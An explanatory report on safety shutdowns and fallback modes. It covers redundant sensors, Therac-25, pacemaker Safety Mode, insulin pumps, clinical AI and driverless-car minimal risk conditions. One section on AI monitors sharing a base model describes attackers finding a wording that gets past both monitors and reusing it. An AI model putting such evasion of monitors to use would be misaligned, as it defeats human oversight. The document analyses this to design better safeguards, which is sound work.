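These figures cover only the sensors. Engineers calculate the probability that the whole function will fail by adding the figures for the sensors, the logic solver and the valves. If the function relied on a single valve that was as unreliable as a single sensor, it would miss at least 1 danger in 228, however many sensors it had.

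### Failures with a common cause

No real set of sensors goes 32,000 years between false alarms, because the same dirt can block all three or the same technician can set all three wrongly. Engineers commonly allow for this with a beta factor, the share of each sensor's failures that affect every sensor at once. The shared failures behave like one extra sensor on which the whole group depends. This adds beta × D × T / 2 to the probability of failure on demand, and beta × S to the spurious trip rate of the two-out-of-three arrangement.

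With a beta of 5 percent, the example becomes:

| Voting | Dangers missed | Share of missed trips due to common causes | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | 1 in 228 | – | 23 years |
| One-out-of-two | 1 in 4,100 | 90% | 11 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 1 in 3,500 | 76% | 450 years |

Common causes now account for most missed trips in both arrangements and about 99 percent of spurious trips under two-out-of-three voting. Lundteigen and Rausand similarly find that common causes contribute about 87 percent of the probability of failure for two-out-of-three voting with a beta of 10 percent.

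The beta factor also limits how much extra sensors can help. With a beta of 5 percent, a group of identical sensors can be at most 20 times as reliable as one sensor, however many are added. Testing a single sensor more often can help about as much as adding sensors. A single sensor tested every month would miss about 1 danger in 2,700, close to the rate for three sensors tested once a year, but testing more often would not reduce its spurious trips.

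Missed and spurious trips can have different causes, so they may need different beta factors (the fraction of failures that come from a cause shared by several components). For example, Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that a stuck actuator can keep a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early.

### Two AI monitors built on the same model

In the earlier example, the AI monitor checked 100,000 agent tasks. It missed one of the 100 dangerous ones and stopped 999 harmless ones. Suppose the operator adds more monitors of the same quality. The table compares monitors whose errors are independent with monitors that share half their errors, as they might if they used the same base model.

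| Arrangement | Dangerous tasks missed, independent errors | Dangerous tasks missed, half shared | Harmless tasks stopped, independent errors | Harmless tasks stopped, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1 | 1 | 999 | 999 |
| Two, either can stop a task | 0.01 | 0.5 | about 2,000 | about 1,500 |
| Three, two must agree | 0.03 | 0.5 | about 30 | about 500 |

A second monitor cuts missed harmful tasks by a factor of 100 if the monitors' errors are independent, but only by half if half of the errors are shared. With half shared, it still stops about 50 percent more harmless tasks. A third monitor then reduces the false alarms but catches almost no additional harmful tasks.

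The figure of one half is only an illustration. To measure the actual fraction, an operator could run both monitors on the same 10,000 dangerous test tasks. Each would miss about 100, and the operator could count how many tasks both missed. Without such a test, the operator has little basis for assuming that the overlap is small. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) accept that independently developed components make a system more reliable, but say it is very hard to show by how much, because "you cannot simply assume that failures are independent".

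The beta factor may also make AI monitors look more reliable than they are. A sensor fails during use and staff can replace it after the next test, whereas a model has its blind spots from the start and restarting it does not remove them. Attackers can also search for these blind spots. Once they find a wording that gets past both monitors, they can use it every time, and the average miss rate no longer describes their chance of success.

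An input that misleads an agent may also mislead a monitor that shares its base model, a problem similar to that of the tank with one level sensor. A fixed rule, such as a daily limit on payments, is a cruder check than a second model, but it fails for different reasons.

### Running the plant with a broken sensor

The safety system can also degrade, and the company must then decide whether the plant may keep running. Lundteigen and Rausand compare three ways to repair one sensor of a one-out-of-two pair, in which either sensor alone can trigger a shutdown. The company can disconnect both sensors and run without protection, disconnect only the broken one and rely on the other, or stop the plant until the repair is done.

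In one example, each sensor has one dangerous undetected failure per million hours and a repair takes a month. Disconnecting both sensors adds about 0.0015 to the average probability of failure on demand, nearly 60 times what the pair's hidden faults contribute. Keeping the second sensor in service adds less than 0.00004. Stopping the plant adds nothing, because the plant needs no protection in its safe state, but it interrupts production and requires a restart.

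The reduced mode is therefore a reasonable choice for a short repair, as long as the remaining sensor works. An operator who has to take one of two AI monitors offline for an update faces the same choice, and it again depends on how good the remaining monitor is by itself.

### When the stop itself is dangerous

A running chemical plant holds heat, pressure and reacting material in balance. As Perez explains, cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the accident the shutdown was meant to prevent, such as a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. Engineers therefore plan the order of the steps in advance. If a reaction gives off heat, for example, the cooling has to keep running after the feed has stopped. American law also lets people stay on site to end operations "in a safe and orderly manner" when a court halts work because of an imminent danger.

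IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes a category 0 stop, which removes power immediately, from a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt before removing power. A heavy spindle may coast for a long time after a category 0 stop, whereas its motor can brake it quickly in a category 1 stop. However, a category 1 stop requires the motor and its controls to work, so it is a poor choice when they may have failed.

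Perez cites a 1989 report on escalators in the Washington Metro. A normal stop brought an escalator gently to rest within 60 inches, but the emergency button stopped it immediately. Officials worried that pranksters would press the button and make riders fall.

A safety response that would be right in an emergency can do harm when nothing is wrong. Lundteigen and Rausand mention an airbag that inflates during normal driving, and a valve that closes by mistake on the outlet of a production separator, a vessel that splits a well's output into oil, gas and water. If fluid keeps flowing in, the vessel fills up.

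Restarting a plant adds risks because heating and repressurising stress the equipment, and operators have to perform steps they rarely practise. Ye lists human error during reset and restart among the reasons to keep spurious trips rare. Frequent trips also lead operators to distrust the safety function and bypass it.

Restart risk can change which design is safest. Suppose the plant in the worked example faces a real danger once in ten years, and one restart in 1,000 causes an accident as bad as the one the function guards against. With the 5 percent common-cause share, the expected accidents per million years are:

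| Voting | From missed trips | From restarts after spurious trips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | 438 | 44 | 482 |
| One-out-of-two | 24 | 88 | 112 |
| Two-out-of-three | 29 | 2 | 31 |

The totals leave out restarts after genuine trips, which are about equally common in all three designs. One-out-of-two voting misses the fewest dangers, but restarts after its false trips cause more accidents than its failures to trip. Two-out-of-three voting is safer overall, although it misses slightly more dangers.

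### Finding something to measure in an AI system

A pressure limit works because pressure is easy to measure and closely related to the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a few readings of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity are enough to monitor a reactor core, without a detailed model of what happens inside it. They call the region in which a system stays safe its viability domain. A simple external device, called a guard, can keep the system inside this domain even if nobody fully understands how the system works.

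When an AI model controls a pump or a furnace, a separate guard can still enforce the plant's own limits without information about how the model works. For an agent that works with software, an operator can cap the money it spends, the files it deletes or the messages it sends. These caps limit the damage, but they do not detect a wrong payment that is below the cap.

If the harm lies in what a text means, as with bad medical advice, there is no quantity like pressure to measure. The usual substitute is a second model that judges the text. The second model's error rate depends on what people ask, while a pressure sensor's failure rate depends mostly on its parts and surroundings.

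To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous tasks, an operator needs to test it on about 3,000 dangerous tasks without a miss. The test tasks must resemble the dangerous tasks that occur in real use.

A monitor that catches 99 percent of dangerous tasks has a failure probability of 0.01, on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. But those bands are for functions that act less than once a year. If the 100,000 tasks arrive every day, the monitor misses about one dangerous task a day, or 42,000 per million hours. That is about 4,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1 in continuous use. The comparison is harsh, since most missed tasks would not injure anybody, but it shows that the same catch rate protects much less when dangers are frequent.

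Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards or layered protection in the corporate and national AI safety frameworks they examined in 2024. Those frameworks relied on adjusting the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse", and on tests such as red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

### The Simplex arrangement

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to let engineers use a controller they could not fully verify. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have checked thoroughly, and a switch that hands control to the simple one when the system gets too close to the edge of its safe region.

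The switch has to act while the simple controller can still prevent the accident. Suppose an AI model controls the filling of a tank that overflows at 10 metres. The level can rise by at most 0.1 metres a minute, the switch reads it once a minute, and the simple controller needs two minutes to close the valve. In the worst case, the level rises by 0.3 metres after the last acceptable reading before the valve is closed. The switch must therefore give control to the simple controller at 9.7 metres at the latest, and somewhat lower to allow for errors in the reading.

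The tank's safety now depends on the level sensor, the switch, the simple controller and the valve, but not on the AI model. The tradeoff is that the plant performs somewhat worse whenever the simple controller is running. Engineers usually require the level to fall well below the limit before the AI model regains control, so that control does not switch back and forth every few minutes.

Simplex needs a known safe region and a simple controller that can keep the system inside it. A chatbot has neither, since no simple, verified program can write its answers for it. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) describes a more modest version, in which the backup for a machine-learning component uses conventional methods and may be a "fail-safe null action". For a chatbot, this would mean giving no answer or a fixed one, which is an adequate backup only if inaction is safe.

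### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the guidance from CISA

ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report, covers the use of AI in and around safety functions. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI by technology and by use. Class I technology can meet the existing safety standards. Class II technology can meet them only in part, but additional methods can make up for the shortfall. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. Deep-learning models are likely to be in Class II or III.

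The levels of use run from A to D:

| Level | Role of the AI | Is Class III acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety system while it operates | No known method |
| B | Used only to develop the safety system | No known method |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | No known method |
| D | Separated from the safety function, with no effect on it | Yes, under existing risk-reduction concepts |

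Only at level D may the model go on learning during operation. At the other levels, its training must be finished before use.

One of the report's examples for level C is AI that changes how often the safety system has to act. This seems to include an AI model that runs a plant under a conventional shutdown system. The quality of the model matters even when the shutdown system is good. If the model's mistakes raise dangerous events from one every ten years to one a year, the same shutdown system will let through ten times as many accidents, and the plant will have ten times as many genuine stops and restarts.

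In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, representing seven countries in total, published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical processes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's output falls below performance or safety limits. It also advises them to plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system, and to compare the number of false alarms with that of real events.

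The guidance gives no numerical thresholds, so each operator has to derive them from the process. It also says that operators can move from fixed limits to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns, as they gain experience. This may catch subtler faults, but the error rate of a learned detector depends on its inputs, which is the same problem that arises with some sensors.

CISA also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. In the tank example, if an operator needs ten minutes to decide before the valve starts to close, the level can rise by another metre, so the limit has to drop from 9.7 to 8.7 metres. If a process becomes dangerous within seconds, the stop has to be automatic.

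Returning to a non-AI system also requires people who can still run it. The agencies warn that relying on AI can cause operators to lose the skills they need to work the equipment manually. A company that never practises running without the AI may not discover this loss until the AI fails.

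## Medical devices that patients cannot do without

A chemical plant is normally safe once it has stopped, but a patient's illness continues when a medical device stops. A radiotherapy machine must above all not act wrongly, because if it cuts its beam, the clinic can usually finish the treatment another day. A ventilator must keep running, because a patient may be minutes from death without it. The same is true of a pump that delivers the drug holding up a patient's blood pressure. A pacemaker is indispensable to patients whose hearts would barely beat without it, but merely useful to those who need only an occasional extra beat.

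### Single faults and essential performance

IEC 60601-1, the general international standard for medical electrical equipment, covers radiotherapy machines, ventilators and infusion pumps. A separate series of standards, ISO 14708, covers implanted pacemakers.

IEC 60601-1 requires the risk to stay acceptable when any one fault occurs, such as a broken wire or a failed protective device. A manufacturer can rely on a single protection if its chance of failing is negligible. Otherwise it can use two, provided that the failure of one will be detected before the other is likely to fail. Like a pair of pressure sensors, both protections can still fail from the same cause, which is more likely if one program both controls the machine and checks it.

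The standard also requires manufacturers to identify a device's essential performance, which means any clinical function whose loss, or degradation beyond stated limits, would create an unacceptable risk. After a single fault, the device must maintain that function or otherwise keep the risk acceptable. For a radiotherapy machine, stopping the beam is usually enough. The standard for intensive-care ventilators allows either ventilation within the set limits or an alarm. The alarm calls a nurse, who can take over by squeezing air into the patient's lungs with a bag, so it protects the patient only if somebody is close enough to respond.

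### Therac-25: what the interlocks had done

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, which installed eleven of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses that these machines gave between June 1985 and January 1987.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because the filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, nothing weakened or spread it before it reached the patient.

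On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks (devices that prevent an action unless set conditions hold) guarded against unsafe operation in the rest of the machine. The computer only added convenience to hardware that could work safely without it. For the Therac-25, AECL left out some of this hardware and relied on software for many of the checks. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, the analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion and gave no justification for the figure.

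The Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared some code, so we can compare the effects of the same error with and without protective circuits. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students used it. The physicist Frank Borger traced these seemingly spurious stops to unusual ways of editing the treatment settings, and then to the software error behind two fatal Therac-25 overdoses in Texas. Leveson and Turner explain that the Therac-20's circuits prevented this danger by keeping the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance.

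### How frequent pauses taught operators to continue

The Therac-25 could stop in two ways after detecting a problem. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset. After a "treatment pause", the operator could press the P key to proceed with the same settings, up to five times before the machine forced a reset.

Pauses were common, and the display showed little more than the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. One such day a week would mean about 2,000 harmless malfunctions a year. Leveson quotes an operator who had become used to them and had been told in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

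In July 1985, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, paused five seconds into a treatment and displayed a reading of no dose. The operator pressed P to proceed, and the same thing happened again. After the fifth pause, the machine suspended treatment, and a technician found nothing wrong. A technician from AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

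In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to electrons. The machine paused with "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she could not know that the patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table. She pressed P to continue, and the beam struck him again. He died five months later. A second patient in Tyler received an overdose in April and died within three weeks.

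The dose display gave a low reading because the very high dose had saturated the chambers that measured it. The display indicated an underdose, which was familiar from past pauses, so pressing P was a sensible response. The Therac-25 did stop by itself, but it classified a possible overdose as a minor problem and gave the operator false information for deciding whether to continue.

In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator had asked AECL to turn pauses after dose-rate malfunctions into full suspends. AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three. The lower limit would not have helped the first Tyler patient, who was struck twice. A full suspend would have spared him the second exposure, but only a check that kept the beam off could have prevented the first. The regulator and the Hamilton clinic had both asked for such a check, an independent device to verify the turntable's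 position, but AECL had not installed one.

### Taking the Therac-25 out of routine use

After another overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation. In February it asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machine, and Canada did the same. The recommendation lasted until August. The FDA allowed an exception for patients whose need for treatment outweighed the risk, if staff took extreme caution.

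The corrections included an independent sensor for the turntable and a hardware circuit that cut off the beam after one pulse if the radiation was too high. Leveson and Turner see the circuit as protection against a wide range of hardware and software faults, including undiscovered ones. They also warn against removing standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. For an AI model that plans or delivers treatment, a fixed dose limit could serve as a separate safeguard.

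### When a pacemaker's Safety Mode interrupts pacing

A fault in Boston Scientific's Accolade family of pacemakers harmed patients by triggering a backup mode meant to protect them. Variations in how workers assembled some batteries caused an unexpected concentration of lithium salts, which raised the batteries' internal resistance. When the pacemaker used more power, usually to communicate by radio with a doctor's equipment, the voltage could dip and the system could reset itself. Three resets within 48 hours put the pacemaker into the backup mode, called Safety Mode, according to Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024).

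Safety Mode is a reduced mode with fixed settings. It paces the lower chambers of the heart at 72.5 beats a minute and stops coordinating them with the upper chambers. It also switches to unipolar sensing, which measures the voltage between the tip of the wire in the heart and the pacemaker's metal case. At the very high sensitivity of 0.25 millivolts, the pacemaker can register signals from the chest muscles as heartbeats and withhold its own pulses, as it would if the heart were beating by itself. Patients can faint or die if they don't have an adequate rhythm of their own, while others may notice little.

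Nobody can reverse Safety Mode. FDA's *Pacemaker Recall* advises immediate replacement for patients at high risk from interrupted pacing and non-urgent replacement for others. It counted 832 injuries and two deaths. By March 18, 2026, the company had reported 2,557 serious injuries and four deaths, according to FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*. These counts of reports do not give an individual patient's risk. The 2024 notice better indicates how often the fault occurred, with about 700 confirmed malfunctions among 203,000 affected pacemakers, or one in 290.

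### Which patients should have the device replaced early

In 2024, Boston Scientific recommended early replacement of the affected pacemakers only for patients who would be at risk in Safety Mode, once the battery had four years or less left. It advised against replacing all the affected pacemakers as a precaution.

A rough calculation shows why the advice differs between patients. Suppose that bringing the operation forward adds a 0.4 percent chance of serious harm. Early replacement is then worthwhile if the chance of entering Safety Mode, multiplied by the chance of serious harm once there, exceeds 0.4 percent. The notice gives the share of devices that entered Safety Mode within nine years:

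| Device | Entered Safety Mode within nine years | Chance of serious harm in Safety Mode that would justify early replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Affected resynchronization pacemaker, used in heart failure | 2.0% | Above 20% |
| Affected two-chamber pacemaker, standard battery | 0.6% | Above 67% |
| Pacemaker outside the affected group | About 0.1% | None is high enough |

The 0.4 percent is only an assumption, and a doctor would want the risk over the remaining years instead of the first nine. But no plausible change to these numbers would make the answer the same for a patient who needs pacing for every heartbeat and one who rarely needs it.

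About 70 percent of the Safety Mode events happened during pacemaker checks in a clinic, because the checks used radio power. Remote monitoring could therefore trigger the fault at home, where nobody could help, but it could also reveal that the fault had happened. Boston Scientific preferred replacing at-risk patients' pacemakers early to giving up remote monitoring. CSANZ, the cardiac society of Australia and New Zealand, instead suggested considering whether to take some higher-risk patients off remote monitoring.

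### How much of the harm came from the backup's design

Hauser, Kapphahn-Bergs and colleagues searched FDA reports from 2021 to 2024 for harm involving the backup modes of four manufacturers' pacemakers (*Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients*, 2025). Of the 574 major events they found, 525 involved Boston Scientific's Safety Mode, 31 Abbott's equivalent, 18 Medtronic's and none Biotronik's.

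The battery fault put many Boston Scientific pacemakers into Safety Mode, their backup mode, so there would have been more reports even with a better design. The totals therefore don't show that a pacemaker in Safety Mode is more dangerous than one in the Abbott or Medtronic backup modes. The kind of harm is stronger evidence. Reports described interrupted pacing in 204 of 349 fainting episodes in Safety Mode, but in none of those reported in the Abbott and Medtronic modes. Hauser and colleagues attribute most of the harm to Safety Mode's high sensitivity and conclude that the mode may be unsafe for patients who depend on their pacemaker.

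The problem was known before the Accolade recall. In December 2023, the Heart Rhythm Society's *Update to 2021 Advisory Regarding Certain Boston Scientific Pacemakers* passed on Boston Scientific's warning about interrupted pacing during Safety Mode in an older family of devices. Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues (2025) report that the warning described pauses of about 20 seconds and three deaths. *High-impedance alerts with pulse generator—Lead mismatch* describes a related switch, which changes a pacemaker to unipolar sensing when a wire seems faulty. After the switch, two patients had pauses so long that they needed early surgery.

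A reduced mode that paces reliably and is suitable for the days before an operation may still do harm if it runs for months. Martignani, Spadotto and colleagues (2026), in *Adverse outcomes due to atrioventricular synchrony loss induced by temporary VVI pacing*, followed 93 patients whose doctors set their recalled two-chamber pacemakers to pace only the lower chambers for six months, then restored normal pacing. Heart failure put 22.6 percent of the patients in hospital during the simpler mode and 6.7 percent in the period afterward. The share of blood that the main chamber pumped out with each beat fell from 57.3 to 53.0 percent, and recovered only to 54.8 percent. All patients went through the two periods in the same order and there was no comparison group, so some of the change may have had other causes.

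### Switching off the radio to keep the pacing

Boston Scientific's remedy is to turn off a less important function early to preserve normal pacing. Updated software tests the battery and, if its resistance is too high, disables wireless communication before the voltage dips can trigger Safety Mode. The clinic then loses remote monitoring.

The first version, released in August 2025, did not always turn the radio off completely. It also misread the battery test near a magnet, so it disabled the radio in some patients who had no battery problem. A second version, in March 2026, corrected both errors. For patients on remote monitoring, a pacemaker that has shut off its radio now appears on a "Patient Not Monitored" list after 14 days, so the clinic knows to investigate.

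The FDA notes that one of the battery warnings may be too sensitive and could lead to devices being replaced earlier than necessary. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026) estimates that 7.6 percent of the resynchronization and extended-life models will need early replacement because the test has disabled the radio. These devices would lose about 11 percent of their expected life on average, which is 13 months for a device that would have lasted ten years. For most patients, an earlier planned operation is much better than an unplanned loss of pacing, but the company is working on a more accurate test.

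Some risk of Safety Mode remains during clinic checks, when staff hold a communication wand over the device. This risk applies to patients who depend on pacing, have one of these models with three years or less of battery life, and are not on remote monitoring. Staff can prepare for a pause during a check, but not for one that happens at home.

### Insulin pumps: when stopping is safe for two hours

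Automated insulin delivery connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump. Too much insulin can make a person with type 1 diabetes unconscious within hours, while too little for many hours can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Stopping the pump is therefore safe while glucose is low but dangerous if the pump stays off too long.

Early automated insulin pumps could only suspend insulin. They did so for up to two hours when the sensor reading fell to a set limit, unless the patient intervened, and then resumed delivery. Bergenstal and colleagues tested this on 247 patients for three months (*Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, 2013). A measure combining the depth and length of night-time low-glucose episodes was 37.5 percent lower with automatic suspension than without it, and average glucose control did not get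 worse. Later pumps suspend insulin earlier, when they predict low glucose, and restart when glucose recovers.

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which reached US patients in 2017, also adjusted the background dose by itself. When it lost the sensor signal, it delivered insulin at a cautious fixed rate for up to 90 minutes and then left automatic mode. It also left automatic mode after delivering insulin at its maximum rate for too long, since this could mean that the sensor was wrong or that insulin was not reaching the body. The pump then followed a preset schedule, and the patient had to make any further adjustments. Leaving automatic mode was a reasonable response to missing or doubtful data, but the patient might be asleep, at school or driving when it happened.

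*Real-World Hybrid Closed-Loop Discontinuation* (Messer, Berget and colleagues, 2020) followed 92 young people who started using the 670G. Within six months, 30 percent had given up automatic mode. They complained about calibrating the sensor, the number of alarms and the time the system took. A patient who stops using automatic mode loses its protection on the days when it would have worked, so frequent handovers can do more harm than the faults that cause them.

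Newer systems leave automatic mode less often. In a six-month trial of 168 people, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) found that the 112 who had Tandem's Control-IQ system used its automatic mode for a median of 90 percent of the time. Carlson and colleagues (2022) tested the 670G's successor, the 780G, on 157 adolescents and adults. The pump was in automatic mode about 95 percent of the time and left it about once a week. Trial volunteers get more support than ordinary patients, so these results probably overstate the improvement over the young people in Messer's study. They still suggest that the burden of exits depends a good deal on the design and is not an unavoidable result of making the system safe.

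### Google's retinal screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but early treatment often prevents it. In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist for review, which could take up to ten weeks. The country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Google's model could give a result within ten minutes.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses used a deep learning model at eleven clinics. The model rejected poor-quality images instead of grading them, which protected patients from a false "no disease" result. During the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21 percent. Many clinics had no dark room for taking photographs, so conditions were worse than in the developers' tests.

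More than 21 percent of patients may have been affected. If a screening uses one photograph of each eye, and each photograph independently has a 21 percent chance of rejection, about 38 percent of patients would have at least one rejected. The figure would be 21 percent if a patient's two photographs were always accepted or rejected together.

Patients whose images the model rejected had to see a specialist at another site on another day, which for some meant travel and lost wages. Nurses were frustrated when they had to refer people whose photographs they thought showed no disease, and some retook images several times. As Beede and colleagues point out, nurses differed in how well they could assess the photographs, so letting every nurse overrule the model would not have been a good answer. A better fallback would have been to send the rejected photograph to a specialist, as clinics had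 done before, and ask the patient to travel only if the specialist could not read it.

### Later results for retinal AI

Some later systems reduced rejections by controlling how staff take the photographs. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, a system that diagnoses without a doctor's review, at ten primary care sites in the United States. Trained operators took the photographs, the software told them when to retake one, and they could widen the pupils with eye drops. The system gave a result for 96 percent of the patients whose disease status the researchers could establish. It detected 87 percent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of the others.

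Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) then studied Google's model in Thailand with 7,651 patients at nine sites. Specialists reviewed the images as an additional check. The model detected 91 percent of the patients with sight-threatening disease, compared with 85 percent for the specialists, and both correctly cleared about 95 percent of healthy patients. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* describes the lessons about feasibility and care as more valuable than the accuracy figures. The main lesson of the earlier study was the same, since an accurate model does little for a patient whose photograph it rejects.

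A same-day result can also affect whether patients get an examination at all. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an autonomous AI examination at their clinic or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, all of the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 22 percent of the others. When such a system rejects a patient and sends them back to the usual referral, the patient may therefore never be examined, which is much worse than needing a second appointment.

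### A sepsis alert that a hospital switched off

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works best when it starts early. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from the software company Epic to warn staff about patients who might be developing it. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the hospital turned the model off in April 2020 because of false alerts.

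COVID-19 brought the hospital many patients with fever and other signs that had previously pointed towards bacterial sepsis. Finlayson and colleagues call such a change dataset shift, meaning that the data a model receives in use no longer resemble the data its developers used to build it. The model had not changed and no component had failed, so an ordinary hardware check would have found nothing. Clinicians noticed the excess alerts, and the hospital's committee for clinical AI had the authority to switch the model off.

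Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) measured the effect at 24 US hospitals by comparing the three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases with the three weeks after. The number of daily alerts rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by 35 percent. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis, but the extra alerts still added to the work of staff who were already short of time.

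Switching the model off was fairly safe because doctors and nurses had continued to look for sepsis themselves. Data from before the pandemic suggest how much the hospital lost by doing so. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) studied the same model at Michigan and found that it missed 67 percent of 2,552 patients with sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients, or 7 percent of those with sepsis, whom clinicians had not treated with timely antibiotics. These were the most patients it could have helped, and some of the alerts may have come too late. Switching the model off would have been much riskier if the hospital had relied on it and cut back its ordinary checks.

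### Choosing the safe state for each patient

The right fallback can differ between two people with the same device. *Sequential leadless pacing after battery depletion*, a 2026 case report, describes a patient whose doctors implanted a new pacemaker alongside the old one. The manufacturer's instructions were to turn the old one off. Because the patient depended on pacing, the doctors left it running as a backup at 30 beats a minute until they could confirm that the new device was stable. They accepted a small theoretical risk that the two would interfere with each other. For a patient with a reliable heartbeat of their own, following the instructions would have been the obvious choice.

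Safety Mode allowed no such choice because its settings were fixed at the factory. The advantage of fixed settings is that the backup does not depend on stored data that a fault may have damaged. A manufacturer could keep most of this advantage by building in two simple, thoroughly tested backup modes and letting the doctor select one in advance. A patient who depends on pacing could have a mode that is less sensitive, or one that sends pulses regardless of what it senses. Such pulses can compete with a patient's own heartbeat, so this mode would suit other patients less well.

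Doctors cannot always tell which patient needs which mode. Boston Scientific warns that exercises meant to provoke muscle signals do not reliably predict who would lose pacing in Safety Mode. A patient's condition can also change over the years with a pacemaker, so doctors need to review the choice at each check-up.

A hospital that uses AI often already has the information to tell which patients can easily get care another way. A retinal model can freely reject photographs at a clinic where a specialist will read them the same day. At a clinic whose patients would have to travel for hours to see a specialist, a rejection should first lead to a retake or a remote reading. The threshold for stopping then depends on how much harm the particular patient would suffer from going unserved, not on an average over everyone who uses the system.

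## Where a driverless car stops, and what happens when a fleet stops at once

The harm a driverless car does by stopping depends mainly on where it stops. A car stopped on a quiet side street may inconvenience nobody, but one stopped in the middle lane of a ring road endangers its passengers and the drivers behind it. A robotaxi company runs hundreds of cars on the same software and data links, so one fault can stop many of them within minutes.

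### The minimal risk condition

Engineers call the state a driverless car enters after a fault its minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 4, the level robotaxi companies claim, the driving system must reach this condition by itself, whereas a Level 3 system may prompt a person in the car to take over.

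A stop in the current lane, a stop at the roadside or a return to the depot can each qualify as a "minimal risk condition" under J3016. The term suggests more safety than the definition requires, because J3016 sets no limit on the risk that remains. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that the condition is only the least risky state available at the time, which may still be unsafe. International rule-makers have begun to write "mitigated risk condition" instead.

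Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) published a proposal to split the minimal risk condition in two. The attainable condition is the best stop the driving system can manage in its present state. The expected condition is the best stop a fully working driving system could manage with the same vehicle on the same road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both are a stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may only be able to stop in its lane, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, so the driving system has failed. Without the distinction, a car that could only ever stop in its lane would always reach its minimal risk condition, and its maker could call it Level 4.

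### What each kind of stop needs

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) describes three outcomes after a fault. In order of difficulty, the car can stop in its path, park outside the traffic lanes, or finish the trip, perhaps at lower speed or only on certain roads.

| Response | What must still work | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Brakes, some steering, sensing of the road ahead | Other vehicles hit the car or cannot get past |
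| Pull over and park | Brakes, steering, propulsion, sensing to the side and behind, and a free space | The car makes a mistake while changing lanes |
| Finish the trip slowly | The whole driving system, with a backup for the failed part | A second fault on the way |

Even for the simplest stop, a car braking gently from 120 kilometres an hour, at 2 metres per second squared, needs 17 seconds and 280 metres. The consortium therefore advises designers to always keep enough power, sensing and control in reserve for a controlled stop, and to make sure that the car then stays put without power. If a fault disables the driving system completely, a separate function of the vehicle has to brake the car in its path.

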